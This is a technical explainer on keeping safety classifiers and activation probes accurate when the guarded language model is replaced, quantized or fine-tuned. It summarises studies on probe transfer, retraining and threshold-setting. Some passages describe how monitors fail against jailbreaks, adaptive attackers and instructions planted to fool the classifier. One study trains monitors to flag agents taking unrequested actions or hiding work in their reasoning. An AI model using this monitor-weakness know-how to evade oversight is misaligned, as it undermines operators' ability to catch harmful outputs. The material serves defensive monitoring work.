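The most obvious obstacle is that models differ in width. Qwen2.5-3B's activations have 2,048 numbers per token, so a probe with 4,096 weights has twice as many weights as there are numbers to multiply. Models also differ in depth, so a probe trained on layer 25 of a 32-layer model has no exactly equivalent layer to read in a 60-layer model.

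Even when two models have the same width and depth, their numbers mean different things, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes the hundredth number in one model encode the same information as the hundredth in the other. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. They trained probes on multiple-choice trivia questions to predict either the model's choice or the correct answer, then applied each probe directly to the other model.

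The probes had an average AUC of 0.966 on the models they were trained on, but 0.480 when moved to other models, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On individual tasks, the moved probes scored between 0.196 and 0.695, so some ranked the answers largely backwards. Moved probes for unsafe answers were also close to guessing, with an average of 0.497.

### Describing texts by their angles to shared examples

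Two models may use different coordinates and still agree about which texts are similar. Bakker and Louizos use this agreement to build a probe that can move. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and run them through both models. They then describe each new text by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. For two lists of numbers u and v, the angle is

angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

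where |u| is the length of u. The next table shows the idea for two imaginary models with two numbers per token. Model B's coordinates are Model A's turned by 90 degrees.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1, a cake recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Anchor 2, a guide to burglary | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New answer | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Ordinary probe: first number + second number − 1 | 0.4 | −1.2 |
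| Angle from the new answer to anchor 1 | 53° | 53° |
| Angle from the new answer to anchor 2 | 37° | 37° |
| Anchored probe: first angle − second angle | 16 | 16 |

With a threshold of 0, the ordinary probe flags the answer in Model A and misses it in Model B. The anchored probe flags it in both, because rotating the coordinates leaves the angles unchanged. This probe would also work if Model B had three numbers per token, since there would still be two angles. Real models aren't exact rotations of each other, so their angles match only roughly.

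For the real probes, Bakker and Louizos picked anchors at random from the training data, 300 for trivia and 600 for safety. They joined the activations from all layers into one list, which removes the need to match layers between models. For Llama-3.1-8B, that list has 131,072 numbers. The 600 anchors reduce it to 600 angles, and the probe learns a weight for each. Moving the probe to a new model requires running the anchors through that model, but no labels from it.

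With Llama-3.1-8B, the anchored probe needs about 79 million multiplications to compare one token with 600 anchors. This is about 19,000 times as many as an ordinary probe needs, but only about 1% of the model's own computation.

On the trivia tasks, anchoring raised the average AUC of probes transferred between Llama and Mistral from 0.480 to 0.940. Half of these tasks were easy for an anchored probe because it only had to predict which option the model was about to pick. On the other half, where it had to identify the correct option, the average was about 0.89.

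### Anchored probes for safety

For the safety test, six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families each answered 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 1,000 from Toxic-chat, a collection of real user conversations. Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers, and the probes learned to predict its labels. The results therefore measure how well the probes match Llama Guard 3's labels, including any that are wrong.

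The table gives AUC, then recall at a 10% false-positive rate. For the last row, Bakker and Louizos used the other labelled models to choose the probe most likely to transfer.

| Probe | BeaverTails AUC | Toxic-chat AUC | BeaverTails recall | Toxic-chat recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on the guarded model | 0.965 | 0.886 | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Anchored, trained on the guarded model | 0.949 | 0.875 | 82.0% | 65.9% |
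| Anchored, moved from another model | 0.811 | 0.816 | 55.4% | 47.7% |
| Anchored, moved from the best-looking source | 0.864 | 0.836 | 63.5% | 53.0% |

Anchoring reduced performance only slightly, but moving the probe reduced it a lot. AUC understates this loss. On Toxic-chat, moving a probe from the source that looked best lowered AUC by only 0.04 but lowered recall by 13 percentage points.

A false-positive rate of 10% is also far higher than most operators could accept. On average, 5.6% of the BeaverTails answers were unsafe. Among 1,000 such answers, the best moved probes would catch about 36 of the 56 unsafe ones and wrongly flag 94 safe ones. At the 0.5% false-positive rate used in earlier examples, recall would be lower.

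These averages include some complete failures. On BeaverTails, the probe moved from Llama to Mistral had an AUC of 0.829, but the one moved from Mistral to Llama had an AUC of 0.429, which is worse than guessing. Mistral's probes worked poorly on most of the other models, although other models' probes worked well on Mistral. Probes transferred only slightly better within model families (average AUC 0.849) than between them (0.808).

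Results were worse on two of three newer models that Bakker and Louizos had kept out of the original group.

| New guarded model | BeaverTails, moved probe | BeaverTails, own probe | Toxic-chat, moved probe | Toxic-chat, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.792 | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.630 | 0.856 | 0.726 | 0.869 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.575 | 0.852 | 0.669 | 0.731 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe and each test used 200 answers. One test of OLMo-3 contained no unsafe answers. On Toxic-chat, GPT-OSS's own probe was also weak, so moving the probe between models explains only part of GPT-OSS's low score.

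A separate experiment on mathematics shows more clearly that a probe can fail when moved to another model, even if that model's activations contain the information it needs. The probes had to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a solution, whether its final answer would be correct. The probes moved to GPT-OSS had an AUC of 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787.

Performance was worse when the data changed along with the model. A probe trained on BeaverTails, then moved to a different model and tested on Toxic-chat, had an AUC of 0.651, even after the choice of source. An ordinary probe kept on its own model had an AUC of 0.727 under the same change of data. Much of the loss therefore came from the data.

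This method is attractive mainly because it needs no labels from the new model. But Bakker and Louizos found no reliable way to predict without labels which moves would fail. An operator therefore has to label some of the new model's answers to find out whether the probe works. With a few hundred labelled answers, the operator could usually train a new probe instead. Moving the probe makes most sense as a stopgap during labelling, or when the people who hold the labelled data can't share it.

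### Successors trained from the same base model

Developers make many new models by training an existing base model further on conversations or on another model's reasoning. These new models start with the base model's internal representations, so an ordinary probe trained on the base model is much more likely to work on them than on an unrelated model.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. The training data for the probes was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless ones such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and harmful ones with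 similar wording.

Tsatsos also measured each model's safety direction, which runs from the average activations for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The table shows how far this direction rotated in each successor and how much the moved probe's AUC changed.

| Base model | AUC on the base | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Chat model: rotation | Chat model: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
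| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

A rotation of 35 degrees sounds large, but it need not do much harm. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d widths apart. If the safety direction turns by an angle θ away from the probe, a simple model gives

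AUC = Φ( d cos θ / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 2:

| Rotation | 0° | 17° | 35° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The 90-degree case resembles a direct move between unrelated models, because two random directions among thousands of coordinates are nearly always close to perpendicular.

On the distilled models, the probes did better than this formula predicts, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation between the two groups of scores instead of 82% to 86%. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the direction of its weights, so part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. The successors also separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their base models did, which offset some of the loss.

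An operator can't use the angle to decide whether a probe still works. The angle did not predict the change in AUC, and directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts.

The results were similar on prompts from OR-Bench, which Tsatsos had not used for training. Moving the probe changed its AUC by between −0.015 and +0.053, but its AUC on the base models was only 0.669 to 0.840 to begin with. A simple classifier based on the characters in the prompt scored 0.640, so the probes seem to have relied partly on alarming words.

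This produced many false alarms. At the default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and on the distilled models the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of them.

The threshold therefore transferred less well than the ranking. Choosing it on other data did not solve the problem either. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

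All of these probes judged prompts, so the study doesn't show how well a probe for harmful answers would survive the same changes.

### Quantization and fine-tuning

Operators also change models without replacing them. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. An operator can then merge the added weights into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

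*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) applied 12 such updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four tasks and six layers, with five training runs for each combination, which gave 2,520 comparisons of a probe before and after an update.

| Update | Median AUC change | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left with AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to 8 or 4 bits | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
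| Other weight quantization | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it apparently keeps most of the activations similar too. Fine-tuning, which isn't meant to preserve behaviour, made nearly half of the probes noticeably worse, whether or not the weights were merged.

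The damage also varied with what the probe detected. The next table combines all the updates, including the nearly harmless ones, so the damage from fine-tuning alone would be greater than the table shows.

| Probe | AUC before | Median AUC change | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
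| Harmful prompts | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

For harmful prompts, AUC fell by only 0.024 but recall fell by 10 points, so an operator should measure recall at the false-positive rate they plan to use.

The XSTest probe was the most stable of the four, which helps explain why Tsatsos found so little loss. He also chose the best-performing layer, while Duan's results include layers from the whole network. XSTest probes are not always stable, though. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on as few as 256 examples of refusals and helpful answers, ordinary XSTest probes lost an average of 5 to 10 points of AUC, depending on the model and method. Anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2 points.

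Most of Duan's probes read prompts. In a smaller check, probes that read answers lost a median of 0.082, compared with 0.030 for those that read prompts. An operator who uses a probe as an output classifier can probably expect a larger loss than the main results suggest.

The information itself usually survived fine-tuning. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired the old probes without any new labels, in three steps:

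1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the model before and after the update.
2. Fit a map A that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. For each later text, apply the old probe to A·x instead of x.

In a test of 216 probes, 105 needed no repair and this method repaired the other 111. A repair counted as a success if it recovered half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. To use this method, an operator has to keep the old model or a stored set of its activations.

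### Artificial noise and real updates

One study seems to contradict these findings. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect toxic comments from the activations of two Qwen models. They then disturbed the activations to imitate a model update. A disturbance of 2% lowered AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, the same as guessing.

Average confidence fell much less, from 85% to 73%, and the classifier was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. An operator who monitored only confidence could easily have missed the failure. The paper concludes that developers should retrain such classifiers with every model update.

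The disturbance was larger than the 2% figure suggests. Sahoo and colleagues scaled each comment's activations to a total length of 1, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers. The combined noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, which is 60% of the original length and turns the activations by about 31 degrees. The paper gives the angle as about 1 degree, which doesn't match its own formula.

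Real training can move activations as far as random noise can, but without ruining a probe. In Tsatsos's experiment, distillation rotated the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, and AUC hardly changed. This is probably because training moves the activations of similar texts in similar ways, while random noise moves each text's activations independently. The following example has two harmful and two harmless prompts and a threshold of 0.

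| | Original score | After a shared shift of −1.5 | After independent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful prompt 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Harmless prompt 1 | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Harmless prompt 2 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| **AUC** | **1.0** | **1.0** | **0.5** |
| **Recall at the old threshold** | **100%** | **50%** | **50%** |

A new threshold of −1 would restore the classifier completely after the shared shift, but no threshold could after the independent noise, because the noise changed how the prompts rank by score.

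Both studies report AUC, so the choice of measure does not explain their disagreement. But the example shows why a probe with a stable AUC can still fail in use if the operator keeps the old threshold. This happened with Tsatsos's distilled models, where the old threshold produced extra false alarms.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a puzzling result. When they added the same small change to every comment's activations, AUC again fell to about chance. By their formula, this should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave AUC almost unchanged, so the code may have done something different. They acknowledge that their artificial changes may not resemble real updates. Evidence from real updates is a better guide, and 86% of Duan's probes kept an AUC of at least 0.70 after fine-tuning.

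### Google's probes for Gemini

A probe can also fail even when the guarded model stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

Averaging scores over tokens is one reason a probe can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose 50 tokens of a prompt are harmful and score 4 each, while every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1.5, so a probe with a threshold of 0 flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −0.98, and the probe misses the same request. This matters when an operator changes models, because a new model that accepts longer inputs will probably receive them.

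Training on long prompts would help, but it took more than ten times the resources. Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that use the score of the highest-scoring token, or the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. These probes handled long prompts better but also needed varied training data to cope with other changes in the input. Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

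The best probes were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro used as a classifier. Combining a probe with Flash worked better than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe decided the clear cases, and Flash judged the other 8% or so. One version had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini.

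### Text classifier, probe or both

The choice often depends on how much access the operator has to the model. An operator who rents a model through an online service usually receives only its text and so can't use a probe, while one who runs an open model on their own computers can use either a probe or a classifier that reads text.

| | Text classifier | Probe | Probe first, then text classifier |
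|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | The text | The model's activations | Both |
| Running cost | Can double the total if it is as large as the guarded model | Almost nothing | A small share of the text classifier's cost |
| After quantization | Retest | Spot-check | Spot-check the probe and retest the classifier |
| After fine-tuning | Retest | Retest, then realign or retrain if necessary | Retest both, and realign or retrain the probe if necessary |
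| After a switch to an unrelated model | Retest | Train a new probe | Train a new probe and retest the classifier |

A probe is most attractive when traffic is heavy and the model seldom changes. By contrast, an operator that serves 20 customers, each with their own fine-tuned model, and updates every model monthly would have 240 versions a year. If Duan's results held, fine-tuning would noticeably weaken the probe on nearly half of them. A text classifier would also need retesting, but it would be easier to maintain because its input is still ordinary text.

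Replacing a probe takes fairly little work if the operator has kept the labelled texts, because the labels remain valid. For a probe that judges answers, the operator should add labelled answers that the new model wrote, since its activations may differ between writing a text and only reading one.

Using both a probe and a text classifier, as in Anthropic's system for Sonnet 4.5, keeps compute low and adds a more careful second check. But the text classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on. If the probe passes on 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 90% of those, overall recall is about 86%. If fine-tuning lowers the probe's share to 70%, overall recall falls to 63%, while the text classifier still catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives. The operator can detect this drop by also sending the text classifier a random 1% of the exchanges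 the probe cleared, and comparing how many it flags before and after each update.

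## Choosing between reuse, adjustment and retraining

An operator can keep a classifier unchanged if it catches enough of the new model's harmful answers at a tolerable false-positive rate. Otherwise, the right fix depends on what causes the errors.

### Finding the cause

The operator can go through the errors from the test in this order, which puts the cheap repairs first:

1. Have someone relabel the errors under the classifier's written policy. Where the new label matches the classifier's verdict, rewrite the policy.
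2. Reset the threshold on the new model's harmless answers and measure recall again.
3. Sort the remaining misses by kind of output. If one or two kinds account for most of them, collect training data for those kinds.
4. Fine-tune a trial copy on a few hundred examples of the worst kind and test it on different examples of that kind. If it hardly improves, it probably cannot follow such text, and the operator needs a stronger classifier.

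Suppose the classifier misses 100 answers that the operator considers harmful. Its written policy allows 20 of them, and a lower threshold would catch another 25. Of the remaining 55, 40 contain code. The operator may be able to fix the first 45 by changing the policy and the threshold, without training anything, and should spend most of the training budget on code.

### Rewriting the policy

If the classifier reads its policy from the prompt, the operator can rewrite the policy and repeat the test the same day. But the classifier may not follow the new wording. Training it on many different policies might help.

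In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 19 sets of categories containing 167 policies in total. They varied the categories listed in the prompt during training, and required the classifiers to label text safe or unsafe and name any violated category. The table shows average accuracy on four datasets whose policies were not in the training data.

| Classifier | Correct safe/unsafe label | Correct category |
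|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 91.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, not fine-tuned | 86.9% | 54.5% |
| GSPR, built on Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, not fine-tuned | 92.7% | 76.5% |
| GSPR, built on Qwen3-8B | 93.1% | 79.9% |

Training helped the older Qwen2.5 a lot but improved Qwen3's safe/unsafe accuracy by less than half a point. A recent general-purpose model may therefore follow a new policy almost as well without special training. It may cost more to run, though, because its output is longer. In a separate measurement, Qwen3-8B averaged 371 words per verdict, compared with 78 for the GSPR version.

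Llama Guard 3 kept using its own output format and almost never gave the right category. Its safe/unsafe labels were still usually correct, probably because the new policies mostly matched its built-in definition of harm. A high score on safe/unsafe labels is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is using the operator's policy.

Unusual policies are harder to enforce. Roblox, an online game platform, has rules against soliciting donations and sending players to other sites. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe the company's classifier, Roblox Guard 1.0, in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*. They trained it on three public datasets, each with its own categories, and on about 174,000 synthetic exchanges with answers from three models. On Roblox's own test set, it scored an F1 of 79.6%, compared with 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. When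 trained without the synthetic data, it scored 20.3%.

The paper presents the high score as evidence that the classifier adapts to new policies. But Roblox generated the synthetic data from a policy document and labeled that data using its own rules, so the policy was not new to the classifier. The low score is more informative because it shows that training on several public policies did not prepare the classifier for an unusual one. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 66.3%. An operator with unusual rules could first try a strong general-purpose model with the policy in its prompt, then generate training data from the policy if that is not accurate enough.

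A classifier built for one company's policy may also be a poor choice for another's. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Roblox Guard had an F1 score of 70.3%, compared with 82.1% for ShieldGemma.

### Spending a labelling budget

In the earlier example, changing the guarded model lowered recall from 90% to 74%. Of the new model's harmful answers, 40% were plain, 30% were hedged, and 30% were in code or long reasoning. Reducing the miss rate on one kind of answer raises overall recall by that reduction multiplied by that kind's share of harmful answers.

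| Improvement | Overall miss rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| Halve misses on plain answers (5% to 2.5%) | 25% | 75% |
| Halve misses on hedged answers (20% to 10%) | 23% | 77% |
| Cut misses in code or long reasoning from 60% to 20% | 14% | 86% |

Suppose the operator has the budget for 1,000 labelled harmful answers for training. A random sample would contain about 400 plain ones, but catching every plain harmful answer would add only 2 points of recall. It makes more sense to divide the 1,000 according to each kind's share of the misses, which gives about 80 plain answers, 230 hedged ones and 690 in code or long reasoning. Once the miss rate on answers in code or long reasoning has fallen to 20%, they and the hedged answers each add 6 points to the overall miss rate, so the next batch should contain equal numbers of both.

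If 2% of all answers are harmful and 30% of those are in code or long reasoning, the operator would have to search about 115,000 answers from ordinary traffic to find the 690. Using prompts that tend to elicit such answers is faster, as is having a language model rewrite known harmful answers as code. The operator also needs harmless answers of the same kinds, or the classifier may learn to treat code itself as a sign of harm.

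### Training on the missing kind

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such repairs in production. Sangfor, a Chinese security company, retrained a 1.7B classifier six times, each time to close one gap. Three gaps were new disguises for harmful requests, such as rewriting them in classical Chinese, and three were new subjects, such as help with gambling.

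For each gap, staff supplied a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then wrote about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, the models applied it to harmful and harmless requests from ten categories. For a new subject, they wrote harmless examples on the same subject, such as advice against gambling. A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process.

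Each gap needed its own data. F1 on requests disguised in mathematical symbols rose only from 58.0% to 68.7% over five rounds aimed at other gaps. The sixth round targeted this disguise and raised F1 to 97.0%.

Ming and colleagues also tested training only on the hard examples, those the old classifier got wrong at least once in eight tries or judged with low confidence. The table gives recall and the false-positive rate (FPR) for two gaps.

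| New training examples | Gambling: recall | Gambling: FPR | Role-play: recall | Role-play: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 17.8% | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Hard ones only | 89.9% | 8.8% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Hard ones and some easy ones | 98.9% | 1.5% | 97.7% | 1.7% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.6% | 1.4% |

Training on hard examples alone gave lower recall and more false positives than training on all 4,000 examples. Adding some easy examples fixed both problems while using roughly 55% to 70% of the full batch. An operator who collects only the classifier's mistakes should therefore add examples that the classifier already judges correctly.

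Sangfor's gaps came from changes in what users sent, so these results are indirect evidence about changing the guarded model. For an output classifier, the new model's own labelled answers are the most relevant training data. Answers from several other models may help if the operator expects to change models again. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this but does not establish it. Roblox's experiment does not establish it either, because it removed the answers from three models and the policy-specific examples together.

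### Training on a related task

Labelled examples for the target task may be scarce. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, tested whether training on other tasks could replace them. They used Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters. Each classifier received a question about a text and answered with one token, 1 for yes or 0 for no.

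The main target task was to detect AI agents that did something dangerous or unrequested while working on a coding task. Martin and Roger had about 4,000 records of agents from four test environments, two of which they used for training and two for testing. The other training tasks were to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, requests for help with chemical weapons, and positive film reviews.

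The cyberattack conversations were the most similar of the other tasks and transferred best. Training only on them gave 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent records. For example, if training on agent records raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.92, training on the cyberattack conversations would raise it to 0.89. Film reviews unexpectedly helped with a second target, spotting hidden work on a maths problem in a model's reasoning about biology. Martin and Roger attribute this partly to the untrained classifier's very poor calibration on that dataset.

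Related data also helped when some target data was available. Performance was still improving at 14 cyberattack examples per agent record. Rewording the question or asking for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0 made no difference to the trained classifier. Training on cyberattack requests that contained instructions meant to fool the classifier made it harder to fool with similar instructions in agent records, although this depended somewhat on the training settings.

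However, the classifiers sometimes learned a rule from the training data and ignored the question in the prompt. Martin and Roger describe two forms of this failure:

- Overflowing: a classifier trained to detect cyberattacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation when the question was only about cyberattacks.
- Sticking: after training on harmful conversations, a classifier asked "is the user French?" about similar texts kept answering yes to the harmful ones. Before training, it had answered correctly.

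If an operator fine-tunes a classifier on a new model's answers and later changes the policy, the classifier could stick to its old verdicts. An easy check is to ask it an irrelevant question about harmful texts it has already seen.

Further training on general instructions largely corrected both failures, with only a slight loss of accuracy on the training task. Simply mixing the two kinds of data worked poorly, because each classification example has one token to learn from and each instruction example had about 4,000. One experiment had 3,000 classification tokens and 800 million instruction tokens. Doing all the classification training first preserved most of its benefit.

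The benefits extended beyond one-token answers. When the 8B model reasoned before answering, cyberattack training raised its AUC from 0.84 to 0.94, although the training contained no reasoning. When the trained model summarised agent records, it mentioned the unrequested action no more often than before, but it described the action as suspicious more often. Scores on two tests of general ability did not fall.

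One-token training worked about as well as a basic form of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding correct verdicts). One-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

Martin and Roger also trained a classifier without human labels. The model labelled texts after reasoning about them, learned to give the same labels without reasoning, and repeated the process. After five rounds it was nearly as good as a model trained on the true labels. This could suit an operator with many unlabelled outputs, but any mistake the model makes consistently would enter its training data in every round.

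The study suggests that related data is a useful supplement to target data, and a reasonable starting point for an operator who has nothing better. It provides weaker evidence that related data can replace target data. Nearly all the experiments used Qwen3, and a preliminary test on GPT-OSS-20B found only small, inconsistent gains when the model reasoned. The 75% figure also refers to AUC, so the missing quarter could mean much lower recall at a strict threshold. The operator would still need labelled answers from the new guarded model to measure that loss.

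### Using a stronger classifier

A larger classifier, or one that reasons before giving its verdict, may understand text that the current one cannot. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) measured the benefit of reasoning by training versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same safety dataset. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for the training examples. The table gives average F1 scores as percentages.

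| Version | Standard safety tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, all training data | 83.2 | 84.5 |
| Reasoning, all training data | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.1 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |

Reasoning helped mainly with custom policies. It increased the time per verdict by 171%, or by 35% when limited to one sentence. The researchers trained a classifier that could work with or without reasoning, so an operator could use reasoning only for new policies.

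Training on 5,000 examples worked as well as training on the full dataset on the standard tests. F1 fell to 78.0% with 1,000 examples and to 74.6% with 500, although training on 500 examples for 50 passes raised it to 82.8%. These figures give an operator a rough idea of how much data to collect, but they don't establish that reasoning reduces the amount needed, because no classifier without reasoning was trained on the smaller sets for comparison. All the data was in English.

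Reasoning can also make a classifier worse when few false positives are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a safety classifier with good overall accuracy but a false-positive rate of 15.3%. As the classifiers reasoned, they often became nearly certain that harmless texts were harmful, so a threshold high enough to exclude those texts also misses many harmful ones. An operator who can tolerate only 0.5% false positives should compare recall with and without reasoning at that rate.

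Another option is to combine several verdicts. Martin and Roger got better results by running the same reasoning classifier several times on each text, which multiplies the compute needed. Adding a different classifier is less dependable. In Karne's tests, described earlier, almost no pair beat the best single classifier at the same false-positive rate.

### What retraining can break

Fine-tuning can damage a classifier's existing abilities. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 examples of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Granite Guardian's rate of refusing harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%, and its outputs became unusable. A penalty that limited changes to the classifier's internal representation of harm kept the rate at 75%.

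This was a poor test of normal retraining because it used only 20 harmful prompts, searched the outputs for keywords, and trained the classifiers on data without safety labels. It is a good reason to avoid fine-tuning a safety classifier on unrelated material, but it gives little evidence about the effect of training one on labelled answers.

More relevant training gives better results. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a small classifier learned to detect new jailbreaks through LoRA updates, and its F1 on older prompts changed by at most 0.4 points. Sangfor retrained from the original underlying model in each round, using the data it had kept from all earlier rounds. After six rounds, F1 on six general safety tests had changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points. Keeping old examples in the training data therefore seems a sensible precaution when they are available.

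Retraining may also change the scores, so the operator has to set the threshold again.

Labels from another classifier are easy to obtain but include its errors. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller classifiers to reproduce those labels. On a separately labelled test set, Llama Guard 3 caught 73.6% of harmful prompts and one of the small classifiers caught 70.8%. Both were weak on harmful advice and non-violent crime. The small classifier may have inherited these weaknesses, but the researchers suspect that unclear category definitions made the task harder for every model.

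They found other labelling errors by including texts whose correct labels they knew. Llama Guard 3 often failed to recognise personal information in synthetic examples written to contain it, and it labelled some requests as safe in two collections that contained only harmful ones. An operator can use the same check before accepting a classifier's labels. The final test set needs labels from another source, because a new classifier that copied all of the old one's mistakes would score 100% on a test labelled by the old one.

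### When to test again

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. A retest should therefore measure the base rate of harmful answers as well as the classifier's accuracy.

| Change | Test |
|---|---|
| New weights, from a new version or fine-tuning | Label a new sample of answers, reset the threshold, and measure the base rate and recall |
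| Reasoning mode switched on | Measure prompts, traces and answers separately, as Wu and colleagues did, and check whether the answers have changed |
| New tools | Compare the same harmful act as a chat and as a tool log, and confirm that the classifier receives every call |
| New languages | Classify matched answers in each language, then answers that the model wrote in it |
| New system prompt | Run a fixed set of prompts under the old and new versions, and repeat the full test if harmful answers or false alarms become more common |
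| Retrained classifier or new policy | Repeat all the saved tests, including those for old categories |

The operator should decide what counts as failure before seeing the results. Sangfor deploys a retrained classifier only if its F1 is at least 95% on the new gap and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier gap. If F1 on the new gap is below 90%, the system generates new training data. The classifier failed twice on one of 15 gaps, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the examples were weak in that language. That gap was then passed to human staff.

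Since F1 depends on the base rate, limits on recall and false positives are safer when the guarded model changes. Any of these results should stop a deployment:

- The estimated number of harmful answers reaching users exceeds the operator's limit, even if recall has not fallen.
- Recall at the tolerable false-positive rate could plausibly be below the required minimum. If the classifier catches 125 of 139 harmful answers, for example, its true recall is probably between 84% and 94%, which is not enough to establish a minimum of 85%.
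- The classifier misses most examples of a kind of output that could cause serious harm, even if that kind is rare.
- Retraining has lowered recall on an old category by more than the agreed margin.
- The application does not send the classifier everything it has to judge, such as tool calls or the end of a long answer.

If only one feature causes the failure, the operator may be able to launch without it, for example by leaving tools off until the classifier can read their logs.
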